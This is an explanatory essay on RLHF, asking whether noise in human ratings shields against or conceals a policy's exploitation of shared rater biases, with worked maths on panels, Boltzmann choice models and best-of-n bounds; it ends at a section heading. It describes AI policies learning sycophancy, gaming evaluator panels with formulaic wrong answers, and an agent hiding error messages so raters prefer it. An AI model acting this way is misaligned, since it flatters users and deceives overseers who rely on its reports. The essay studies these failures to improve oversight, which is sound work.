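# Whether noise in human ratings protects against exploitation or hides it

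## Ratings, reward models and two kinds of error

Developers train chat assistants in two broad stages. First, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Then people compare the model's answers, and further training pushes the model toward the kind of answer those people prefer. The second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2-Chat all went through it.

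Raters, the people who compare answers, are inconsistent. Two raters may choose differently between the same two answers, and one rater may choose differently on different days. Raters also share some mistakes, for instance because most people like to hear that they are right. An AI system trained to score well could learn to exploit these shared mistakes. It is much less clear how inconsistency affects that danger, since it might reduce the danger or only make it harder to see.

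### From comparisons to a trained policy

A rater reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them. This is a second model, usually a language model itself, that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

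Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be picked. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Fitting the model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The reasons for those choices don't affect the fit, so if 73% of raters pick A over B, the best-fitting gap is 1 whether they preferred A for its accuracy or its charm.

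Next comes the policy, which is the AI system in training. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually hold the policy back with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far it has moved from the policy it started as. Training then maximizes

average r − λ × KL divergence

where a larger λ means a shorter leash. (Best-of-n sampling is a cheaper alternative: leave the policy alone, draw n responses and keep the one with the highest score.) Either way the human raters have left the room by this point. The policy gets its scores from the reward model, which normally gives the same response the same number every time.

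### Four parts of a rating

It helps to think of each choice as a contest between two private scores, one for each response. The score that rater j gives to response y on occasion t has four parts:

rating = q(y) + s(y) + b_j(y) + e_jt(y)

Here q is the true quality of the response. The shared error s is the average mistake over all raters and occasions, so it is large when most raters err in the same direction. The rater-specific error b is the difference between this rater's usual mistake on the response and s. The occasion error e is the part of the rating that would change if the same rater saw the same response on another day.

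By construction b averages to zero across raters and e averages to zero across occasions. For a large panel, then, both are random error, or noise, and s is systematic error, or bias. (If the nurse in the example below were the only rater, her b would be systematic too. It becomes noise only when other people dilute it.)

Take a user who writes that antibiotics cured his cold in three days and asks how they did it. One response compliments him on acting early and explains how antibiotics kill the cold virus. The other tells him that antibiotics do not act on viruses and that the cold went away by itself. The rater is a nurse, working late. The numbers are invented:

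| | Flattering and wrong | Plain and correct |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3 | 7 |
| Shared error | +4 | −1 |
| The nurse's own error | −2 | +1 |
| This evening's error | +1.5 | −1 |
| Her rating tonight | 6.5 | 6 |

On most days the nurse would rate the plain response 7 and the flattering one 5, because she knows about antibiotics and her skepticism cancels part of the shared error. Tonight she is skimming, and she rates the flattering response half a point higher. If she rated them again in the morning, she probably wouldn't repeat that mistake.

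Across a thousand raters, the nurse's skepticism and someone else's weakness for compliments cancel out, as do bad evenings and good mornings. The average ratings settle near 7 for the flattering response and 6 for the plain one, and adding more raters only makes that ranking more certain.

Some evidence suggests that the shared term in this example is real. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of existing preference data, in which responses that matched a user's views were more likely to win. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found that annotators prefer sycophantic (flattering or agreeing) responses to correct ones "at significant rates", which may not mean most of the time. The table assumes a strong case, in which flattery reverses the order.

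Researchers in educational testing have split scores in a similar way using generalizability theory, which separates the variation due to true scores from the variation due to raters and tasks. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a reliability coefficient of 0.81 for two human raters on two writing tasks, compared with 0.71 for AI raters in the same design. However, such a coefficient counts whatever all the raters would agree on as true score, so it doesn't distinguish quality from errors the raters share.

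Low variation between raters has the same limit. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three raters independently scored each attribute of code that language models had written. The variance due to differences in rater leniency was 0.0014, compared with 2.8027 for the error term. The paper cites this as a sign of high consistency. The low leniency variance suggests that no rater was much stricter than the others overall, but it would have been just as small if all three had overrated tidy-looking code.

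Error that looks like noise can also be partly bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* treats a rater's state as a source of bias that a reward model can learn. If tired raters all lean toward the same kind of response, part of what looked like occasion error recurs and belongs in s.

Raters can also disagree without making a mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes the set of options a rater would consistently endorse from the one they pick when forced to choose. When a rater finds both answers acceptable, having to pick one adds scatter to the data.

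### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a feature of a response that raises its rating without raising its quality, such as the compliment in the antibiotics example. A feature can be an exploit even if it does not reverse a ranking. The same compliment would also raise the rating of the correct answer, and a policy can learn to add it to every response.

But the policy trains against the reward model, which only predicts the raters' scores. If m(y) is the error in that prediction, the policy is trained on the score q + s + m. Exploits of the human raters work through s, and exploits of the reward model work through m. For example, the reward model may have been trained on very few responses in Latin and score them high by accident, though fresh raters would be baffled by them. Either kind of exploit can produce overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during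 training while true quality falls. Developers can detect only exploits of the reward model by collecting new ratings, because fresh raters would fall for the other kind again.

More data reduces m but not s. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers the limiting case of a reward model fitted to infinite data and an exact optimizer. Sycophancy remains even then, because it is in the preferences themselves rather than the result of a failure to model them.

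The exact optimum of the penalized objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/λ), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the starting policy gives a flattering response 10% of the time and a plain one 90%, and 73% of raters prefer the flattering one, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With λ at 1, the flattering share rises to 23%. With λ at 0.25, it rises to 86%, which is higher than the share of raters who prefer the flattering response.

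*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarizes this analysis by stating the general condition as a covariance. To a first approximation, flattery spreads if the starting policy's responses that endorse the user's view earn a higher learned reward, on average, than its other responses. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so the percentages only illustrate the mechanism.

### Noise as a shield and noise as a cover

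According to the shield hypothesis, if the shared error stays fixed and the ratings get noisier, exploits become harder to find. Each rating carries less information about whether compliments raise ratings, so it takes more ratings to establish that they do, and the policy ends up exploiting less for a given budget of ratings and training.

One could test this with an anchor, a measure of quality obtained independently of the ratings (for the antibiotics answer, a check against a pharmacology textbook). If the hypothesis is right, noisier ratings should leave a smaller gap between the policy's score and its quality on the anchor at equal budgets. But noise makes everything harder to learn from ratings, including accuracy, so the hypothesis holds only if noise hinders the learning of exploits more than the learning of quality.

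The cover hypothesis holds that noise hides exploitation without preventing it. Because s does not average to zero, the reward model learns it given enough data, and the policy exploits it however noisy the ratings are. In the example, 27% of raters preferred the plain answer. They were right, but a developer who expects raters to disagree will dismiss their ratings as ordinary noise. If the hypothesis is correct, noisier ratings should leave exploitation on the anchor roughly unchanged, while checks that rely on ratings should detect less of it.

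Noise in human ratings might slow a policy's exploitation early in training and still mislead the auditor at the end. Much depends on how easily each can collect scores, since a policy gets its scores by machine and an auditor has to pay for every human rating.

### The dispute over biased ratings

Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) is a dialogue between Simplicia, who is hopeful about current training methods, and Doomimir, who expects them to end in catastrophe. Doomimir claims that raters with a thumbs-up button will make mistakes, so training favors a system that models the rating process over one that adopts the goal its makers intended.

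Simplicia finds this philosophically plausible but can't reconcile it with experimental results. Networks learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided that the right label stays slightly more common than the most common wrong one. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2024), a partial reproduction of the original experiments, quotes 91% accuracy even at a hundred to one. She therefore asks why biased ratings should reduce performance by more than a little. She gets no direct answer, because the dialogue ends when a mail carrier rings the bell just as Doomimir is about to present his evidence.

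Her case rests on more than label noise. Of the functions that fit a training set, far more do badly outside it than do well, so a counting argument would predict that networks always overfit, but they don't. When researchers trained small networks on modular addition, the data determined the intended function.

In the comments under the dialogue, Davis kept writing in her voice. He granted that RLHF will produce some sycophancy, but argued that threatening or bribing raters would be far from the starting policy's behavior, and that the KL penalty discourages moving that far. He also pointed to a summarization experiment. As the penalty loosened, the reward model's score kept rising, while human preference rose and then fell. Researchers saw the failure in the overoptimized summaries, which were full of tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp", and could study it.

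The commenters' standard answer to Simplicia predates the dialogue. Yudkowsky (2022) wrote in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of 43 reasons why advanced AI is likely to be lethal, that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable".

On this argument, a model of the ratings can't learn random errors because they are unpredictable, but it can learn regular ones, since the explanation that best predicts the ratings includes them. A better reward model therefore fits the regular errors more closely, and a policy that maximizes its reward will seek out the cases in which raters err in the policy's favor. Item 18 adds that fooling the operators can also produce a high reward, so the reward cannot serve as ground truth.

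On this view, the digit experiments are not a counterexample, because their result holds only if the correct label is still the most common one. If pictures of a zero get ten correct labels and 200 random ones, "zero" gets about 30 labels and every other digit gets about 20, so scattered errors leave the correct label in the lead. But errors that are shared can make a wrong label the most common, and a network that learns its data well will then learn that wrong label.

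One commenter illustrated the two kinds of error with two decks of cards, each mixed with a third of the other's cards. If the misplaced cards appear at random, the best predictor ignores them and names the right card every time, but if they appear in a repeating pattern, it learns the pattern.

Another commenter objected that the networks still performed well in some digit experiments with systematic errors, where the wrong labels favored easily confused classes. The reply was that they did so while the correct label remained the most common, but accuracy fell to about half when a wrong label was equally common. Neither point applies cleanly to ratings. A reward model outputs a score rather than a winning class, so a bias too weak to flip a single comparison still changes the score that the policy maximizes.

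In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asks John Wentworth a version of Simplicia's question: why would a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction be catastrophic? Wentworth answers that it wouldn't be if the error were small everywhere. But he claims that ratings are extremely far from what people want in some situations, and that strong optimization leads to those situations.

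Tyre is only partly persuaded. At twenty he set himself a daily target of pages to read and drifted toward light books. It seems to him that the measure was simply inaccurate, even in an ordinary situation. He also suspects that enough examples (he imagines a trillion) might bound what people value on every dimension that matters. Wentworth limits item 20 to what follows if a system optimizes hard for human ratings. Whether training produces such a system is a separate question, and much of Simplicia's optimism is about that question.

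Both camps cite *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A commenter on Yudkowsky's side estimated from the charts that, out of every 100 examples in one language task, the weak supervisor got about 40 wrong and the strong student about 34, and that in 28 of those 34 the student repeated the supervisor's mistake.

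The other side replied that stronger students repeated fewer of the mistakes. Another commenter pointed out that two models will share some errors even when both learn from correct labels, so imitation cannot account for all 28 points. Both sides drew firm conclusions from these figures, although they are rough readings of charts. The commenter who made the estimate argued that learning the supervisor's errors was already the main obstacle to better performance. The opponent argued that, in this instance, larger models do not increasingly copy those errors.

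The experiment at least has correct labels to check against. The summarization result Davis cited measured quality by human preference, so it could expose exploits of the reward model but not of the raters. An answer full of detailed citations that nobody has time to look up would pass in both training and evaluation.

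## What averaging over raters removes and what it keeps

The usual remedy for inconsistent raters is to have several people rate the same response and average their scores. In the antibiotics example, this removed the effect of the nurse's bad evening, but the flattering answer still scored highest. How much averaging helps depends mostly on how strongly the raters' errors correlate.

### The error in an average

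Suppose J raters score a large set of responses. Each rater's error varies from response to response with variance σ², and the errors of two different raters have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. Here that makes J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Taking the mean divides the sum by J, and so divides its variance by J²:

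variance of the mean error = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Suppose J raters each make an error with variance σ². If the errors are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is σ²/J, which falls toward zero as the panel grows. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation ρ, the variance of the average never falls below ρσ².

The same expression equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J. If s is the only error the raters share, then ρσ² is the variance of s across responses, and (1 − ρ)σ² is the variance of the error specific to each rater or occasion. Adding raters increases J, which shrinks only the second term.

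The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise. Setting σ² divided by that number equal to the variance above gives

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between raters' errors is ρ = 0.2, averaging 25 raters reduces error only as much as averaging 25/5.8, or about 4.3, independent raters. A hundred raters are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and no panel at that correlation is equivalent to more than 1/ρ, which is 5.

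Suppose each rater's error has a standard deviation of 2 rating points. If the errors are independent, the average of 25 raters has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.2, it is 0.96 points, and adding more raters could not reduce it below 0.89.

Averaging also increases the proportion of the error variance that is shared across raters, from 20% with one rater to 86% in the average of 25. So if noise does protect ratings from exploitation, averaging removes that protection while keeping the errors that a policy could exploit.

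### How strongly errors correlate

Several recent measurements of ρ come from panels of language models used as judges in place of people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority. On the main dataset the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most 2.6.

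*SynthAVE* (2026) reports nearly the same figures for a panel that checks product data for online shops. Its 21 judges had an average error correlation of 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members. Correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, which suggests that using more families would help. But the benefit may be limited, since in Kohli's panel each of the three most similar pairs consisted of judges from different companies.

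*RoPoLL* (2026) gives ceilings of about 2.0 and 1.4 judges on different datasets. But it appears to correlate the judges' scores rather than their errors. Judges also give similar scores when they are right about the same responses, so the true ceilings may be higher.

People did better in Kohli's comparison, where panels of ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 and a ceiling of 6 to 12 independent raters. These figures are rough, because Kohli drew the ten labels from each item's overall distribution and treated the annotators as interchangeable. They also leave out mistakes that most people make, which matter most here, because Kohli used the human majority as the answer key and so counted those mistakes as correct.

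### Majority votes

Many datasets record only which response a rater preferred, and developers then take a majority vote. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that its members vote independently and each is right more than half the time. The votes are like tosses of a coin weighted toward the right answer. With more tosses, a wrong majority becomes less likely.

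The same arithmetic works in reverse. Suppose an ordinary comparison leaves each rater with a 60% chance of being right, but a misleading one, with a confident wrong answer on one side, leaves each with a 40% chance:

| Independent raters | Majority right, ordinary comparison | Majority right, misleading comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
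| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With 25 raters, the majority is right about 85% of the time on the ordinary comparison but only about 15% of the time on the misleading one. With 101 raters, the majority is almost certain to be wrong on the misleading comparison.

Although these raters are all prone to the same mistake, they are independent once the comparison is fixed, because one rater's vote then gives no further information about another's. Across many comparisons their votes do correlate, even if the raters never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* attributes such correlations to common causes, including shared evidence, shared concepts and shared conditions such as heat or noise. It also describes a dilemma in applying Condorcet's theorem. Votes are independent only if one holds all the common causes fixed, but some of those fixed circumstances will mislead voters, making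 them more often wrong than right.

This is easy to miss when the two kinds of comparison are mixed. Suppose four-fifths of comparisons are ordinary and one-fifth are misleading. A single rater is then right 56% of the time, a panel of 25 about 71%, and an enormous panel 80%, because it gets every ordinary comparison right and every misleading one wrong. Yet the panel of 25 would look healthy, because the correlation between two raters' errors is only 0.026 and the formula would count the 25 raters as 15 independent ones.

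Now suppose a policy trains on these verdicts and learns to write the confident wrong answers, so that misleading comparisons grow from one-fifth to four-fifths of the total. A single rater is now right 44% of the time. The panel of 25, which was more accurate than a single rater before training, is now right only 29% of the time.

Kohli's judges show the same pattern, even though no model was trained against them. If they had erred independently, with the same individual error rates on items of similar difficulty, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, barely better than the best single judge. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their individual error patterns,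 recovered at most 11% of the shortfall on any dataset, since reweighting can't do much when the judges all make the same mistake.

### Disagreement and shared error

In their August 2026 preprint *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab work out what disagreement among judges can reveal about their errors. They consider reward models and language-model judges, but the algebra applies equally to people.

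If two raters' errors on one response are +4 and +2, we can plot them as the point (4, 2), with one rater's error on each axis. This point is the sum of (3, 3) and (1, −1). The first part lies on the diagonal, where both raters have the same error, and it raises their average by 3 points. The second part is at right angles to the diagonal, and its two errors cancel in the average. With more raters, the errors still split into a part that is the same for every rater, which averaging keeps, and a part orthogonal to it, which averaging removes.

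Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the mean squared distance of the ratings from their average. In this example it is 1. Two raters with errors of +5 and −5 would have a disagreement of 25, although their average would be exactly right.

If each rater's error is the shared error s plus a personal part p, and the personal parts are independent of each other and of s, then

variance of the mean error = Var(s) + Var(p)/J

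expected disagreement = Var(p) × (J − 1)/J

The shared error doesn't appear in the second line at all. In the earlier panel of 25, Var(s) was 0.8 and Var(p) was 3.2, so the expected disagreement is about 3.1. If the shared variance were ten times as large, the variance of the mean error would rise from 0.9 to 8.1 and the expected disagreement would still be 3.1. (In practice, raters who differ in strictness on a particular prompt add to the disagreement too, which makes it a still poorer guide.)

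Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no statistic can recover the raters' shared error from their ratings. Let h be any quantity that varies from response to response and averages zero. Adding h to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every rater's error changes the true qualities and the shared errors but leaves every rating the same. Anything computed from the ratings therefore stays the same too.

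In the antibiotics example, the flattering answer averaged 7 and the plain one 6. The flattering answer's true quality could be 3, with a shared error of +4, and the plain answer's could be 7, with a shared error of −1. Or their true qualities could be 7 and 6, with no shared error. Both explanations predict the same ratings from the nurse and everyone else, however many times they rate, so more ratings can't show which is right. Someone has to check the answers against a pharmacology textbook.

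The effective number of raters has the same problem. It depends on how strongly raters' errors correlate, and nobody can tell errors from quality without an answer key or an assumption that takes the place of one. Kohli could calculate it only by treating the human majority as correct.

### What selection can exploit

Some errors that raters share do not affect which answer is selected. Suppose raters enjoy health questions and give every answer to them 2 extra points. The two antibiotics answers now average 9 and 8 instead of 7 and 6, and the same one still scores higher. The extra points cancel in pairwise comparisons. They also cancel in the penalized training objective, because they multiply every response's probability by the same factor, which drops out when the probabilities are rescaled. An offset like this misleads only people who treat the scores as absolute and conclude, for instance,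 that the assistant is better at medicine than at tax law.

The error of +4 on flattery and −1 on plain speech is different because it depends on the response. It changes which answer is rated higher, and a policy can raise its ratings by switching from plain speech to flattery.

Afrin and Shihab bound the damage when best-of-n sampling picks whichever of K candidates has the highest average rating from the panel. An answer can win because it is good or because the panel overrates it, so the winner's rating tends to overstate its quality.

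Let v be the variance of the panel's mean error across answers to the prompt, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with that variance. The chance that the panel overrates a given answer by more than z is then at most e^(−z²/2v). Among K answers, the largest error should lie near the point where this chance has fallen to 1/K. Setting e^(−z²/2v) equal to 1/K and solving for z gives

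z = √(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. The preprint's theorem makes this rough argument exact. Leaving aside any offset common to the whole prompt, the winner's rating overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. The winner's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that.

For raters with an error of 2 points each, the bound on overstatement comes to:

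| Panel | 16 candidates | 256 candidates | 65,536 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 4.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| 25 raters, ρ = 0.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited raters, ρ = 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 25 independent raters | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The bound grows slowly because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. The number of candidates in each column is the square of the number in the one before, yet the bound rises by only about 41%. But it keeps rising, and drafting more answers is usually much cheaper than hiring raters. A correlated panel of 25 with 65,536 candidates has nearly the same bound as one rater with 16.

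These are upper bounds, and some are very loose. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, with normally distributed errors. Average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

The assumption about large errors is a bigger worry than the looseness of the bound. Suppose one answer in ten thousand contains a trick that makes every rater score it 10 points too high. The trick barely affects the variance, but a search through 65,536 answers will probably find it, and a bound calculated from that variance would be far too low. Training a policy makes this worse, because each update changes which answers are common. The preprint extends its bound to searches that use earlier scores, but only if the errors stay centered and well-behaved at every step. It explicitly doesn't cover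 policy training that breaks this condition, which is a large part of what people worry about in overoptimization.

### Measuring shared error with two anchors

Ratings alone can't reveal the shared error, so a developer needs an anchor, such as a specialist's score, to subtract from each rating. The difference reflects the anchor's error as well as the rater's. If a specialist scores an answer 1 point too low, every rater appears to have overrated it by an extra point. This looks exactly like a shared error, and it leaves the disagreement between the raters unchanged. If the anchor's errors are independent and have variance τ², they add τ² to the apparent variance of the panel's mean error.

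Afrin and Shihab's solution is to use two anchors whose mistakes are independent. Let E be the panel's mean error, and let a₁ and a₂ be the errors of the anchors, all with an average of zero. Measured against the first anchor the panel's error looks like E − a₁, and against the second it looks like E − a₂. Multiplying the two gives

(E − a₁)(E − a₂) = E² − E·a₁ − E·a₂ + a₁·a₂

Over many responses, the last three terms average to zero if the anchors' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the panel's. This leaves the average of E², which is the variance the developer wanted. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, estimates from a single anchor rose to 1.626 as its noise increased, while estimates from two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

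The method depends heavily on that independence. If both anchors are doctors who like compliments as much as the raters do, a₁ and a₂ contain the same error as E, so the subtraction removes it and the panel looks better than it is. A noisy anchor has the opposite effect and raises a false alarm. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

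Their attempts with real models show how hard it is to find good anchors. They compared two reward models from different families as anchors. The correlation between the two models' rankings of answers was 0.42 on grade-school math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no exact checker exists and an anchor would be most useful.

Good anchors also require a lot of data. On the math problems, the correct answers were known and the panels' estimated error variance was small, typically 0.017. With only 80 pairs of answers, however, the safety margin for estimation error was 0.61, so the guarantees were valid but uninformative. The researchers estimated that a useful margin would require about 100,000 pairs.

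Averaging did help a little in that test. Compared with single judges, a panel of five reduced overstatement and raised the share of correct answers selected by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly selected better answers than the plain mean. The policy was a very small model that solved only 3% of the problems, so these results may not carry over to stronger ones. (Combining several reward models raises further issues, which a later section covers.)

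### Training against a panel

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, but in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a policy against its evaluators for long enough to see what it would learn to do. The policy was a small language model solving grade-school math problems. An evaluator read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". The evaluator never saw the correct answer, but the researchers had it and could track true accuracy.

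When the policy evaluated its own outputs, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued well past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or adding that it was the only logical conclusion.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward curve became noticeably smoother, but the late collapse remained. The policy again found templates that led most of the evaluators to endorse wrong solutions.

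This fits the variance formula well. Averaging removed errors specific to one evaluator and left the weakness the evaluators shared, which the researchers think was a tendency to agree with whatever a solution asserted. The averaging rule should also have made the panel fairly hard to fool, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so one evaluator that confidently answered "No" could pull the whole reward down.

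The evaluators were models, though, not people. Rentschler and Roberts compare their result to polling a group of humans, which reduces noise without eliminating systematic bias, but they didn't test this comparison. People might well be more suspicious than these small models were of a solution that keeps insisting it is correct. They might also share weaknesses that the models lack. The researchers also didn't measure how strongly the evaluators' errors correlated, so we can't tell from the experiment how much more independent a panel would have to be to prevent the collapse.

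A small amount of outside information worked better than three extra evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable through the same long training when 10% of the evaluation prompts included the correct answer, and it fell slightly but did not collapse when only 1% did.

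## The Boltzmann model of choice and the errors it leaves out

Developers average over raters even when each comparison has only one, because a reward model pools thousands of choices and explains them all with a single formula. That formula includes an assumption about how raters make mistakes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with an added rationality parameter, β, which sets how noisy the rater's choices are. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows the rater picks the higher-reward response more often. With a reward gap of 1, the better response wins 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. With more than two options, the probability of choosing each is proportional to e^(βr), where r is its reward. Researchers call someone who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational, after a distribution from statistical mechanics.

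Choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the rewards. A rater with β = 2 who faces a reward gap of 1 chooses the same way as a rater with β = 1 who faces a reward gap of 2. Developers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

Under this formula, raters err often when two responses are nearly equal and rarely when one is much better. Nothing else about the responses affects the error rate, so a wrong answer that compliments the user should fool raters no more often than an equally wrong answer that doesn't.

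### A rater who settles for good enough

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula for a rater who "satisfices", Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. They assume only that, on average, the rater's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount.

Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the rater's choices average 1.5. Many patterns of choice give that average. The rater might pick the best response half the time and the middle one half the time, or the best one three-quarters of the time and the worst one otherwise. Jeon and colleagues choose the pattern with maximum entropy, which spreads the choices as evenly as the average allows. In this example, the rater picks the three responses 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6% of the time. Each one-point drop in reward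 divides the probability by 2.3, which is the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.83. The value of β rises as the average approaches 2, and is infinite for a rater who always picks the best response.

The derivation produces a β for one set of options. Using the same β for every comparison is a further assumption. If a rater lost 0.27 points on average in every comparison, β would be 1 for pairs with a gap of 1 point but about 0.77 for pairs with a gap of 3.

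Maximum entropy is a rule for when all we know about a rater's mistakes is how much reward they lose on average. Jeon and colleagues present this as a virtue because it adds no other assumptions about the rater. But psychologists know more about how people err, and spreading the errors evenly discards that knowledge.

### What mistakes reveal about reward

An error-free rater picks the better response whether it is slightly better or vastly better. A Boltzmann-rational rater gives away the size of the difference too. Solving the formula for the gap gives

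r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) × log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of choices that go to A. With β = 1, a 55% share implies a gap of 0.2 and a 95% share implies a gap of 2.9. These sizes matter in training, because the penalized objective weighs reward against KL divergence, and because a response can be better in one respect and worse in another.

If a developer knows β, the variance of the estimated gap after n ratings is roughly 1 / (nβ²p(1 − p)). For a true gap of 1, the number of ratings needed for a standard error of 0.1 is then:

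| β | How often the rater picks the better response | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | about 10,000 |
| 1 | 73% | about 500 |
| 2.4 | 92% | about 230 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 22,000 |

The most informative rater in this case is wrong 8% of the time. A nearly perfect rater is less informative than a very noisy one, because the developer sees only one mistake in thousands of choices.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove an extreme version of this using a family of two-action problems in which the same action is best under every candidate reward. A perfectly rational person always takes that action, so watching them reveals nothing about which reward they have. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with a different probability under each reward, so anyone who knew that probability could identify the reward exactly.

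When raters sometimes err, their choices reveal how strongly different factors influence them, including any weakness for flattery. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis that noise protects against exploitation.

### Flattery in the formula

In a milder version of the antibiotics example, the flattering answer is worse than the plain one by 0.5 in true reward, but the compliment makes it seem 1.0 better to raters. They see a gap of −0.5 + 1.0 = +0.5 in its favor. With β = 1, they choose it 62% of the time, compared with 38% without the compliment.

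A developer who fits the Boltzmann model to these choices estimates the gap as log(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5. The standard error is about 0.2 after 100 ratings and about 0.02 after 10,000. With unlimited data the estimate converges to +0.5, although the true gap is −0.5.

The Boltzmann model also fits these choices perfectly. Suppose a third answer is both correct and complimentary, with the same true reward as the plain answer but an apparent reward 1.0 higher. Raters prefer it to the plain answer 73% of the time and to the flattering wrong answer 62% of the time. Rewards of 0 for the plain answer, 0.5 for the flattering wrong one and 1.0 for the third account exactly for all three comparisons. A developer who tested whether raters were Boltzmann-rational would find that they were, even though their choices follow apparent reward rather than true reward.

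If the raters are noisier, with β = 0.2, they choose the flattering answer only 52% of the time, and a developer who still assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 0.1. The noise shrinks the apparent value of the compliment from 1.0 to 0.2, but also the apparent penalty for being wrong from 0.5 to 0.1.

Suppose a policy starts out giving the flattering answer 10% of the time, and training reaches the exact optimum with λ = 0.25:

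| Ratings used to train the reward model | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| Biased raters, β = 1 | 45% |
| Biased raters, β = 0.2 | 14% |
| Unbiased raters, β = 1 | 1.5% |
| Unbiased raters, β = 0.2 | 7% |

Noise reduces exploitation here from 45% to 14%. But with unbiased raters, the same noise leaves more wrong answers, so it doesn't specifically protect quality. The noise has the same effect as a KL penalty five times as strong. If a developer responds to the weak rewards by cutting λ to 0.05, exploitation returns to 45%.

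All this assumes that noise weakens raters' responses to flattery and to quality equally, which may not be true. If tired raters pay less attention to accuracy but enjoy a compliment as much as ever, β applies only to the quality gap, and the flattering answer's net advantage is 0.2 × (−0.5) + 1.0 = 0.9. Raters then choose it 71% of the time, so noisier raters would be easier to exploit.

Raters can share errors because they all see only part of what happened, as well as because they like compliments. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) includes an example in which an AI agent installs a driver and a person sees only the log. The agent can run a command that discards error messages, so an empty log may mean that nothing went wrong or that the agent hid an error. A parameter sets how likely the person thinks a hidden error is.

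Such beliefs fit into the Boltzmann formula because Jeon and colleagues' general version uses the average reward over an option's possible outcomes. Suppose a clean installation is worth 1, a visible error −1 and a hidden error −2. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides an error values it at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. This rater has an 85% chance of preferring the agent that hid its error to the one that reported it, though hiding it is worse by a full point. The preference disappears only if the rater's suspicion rises to two-thirds. Below that level, raters with the same suspicion will all favor concealment, however carefully they choose.

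### Which departures from the model do harm

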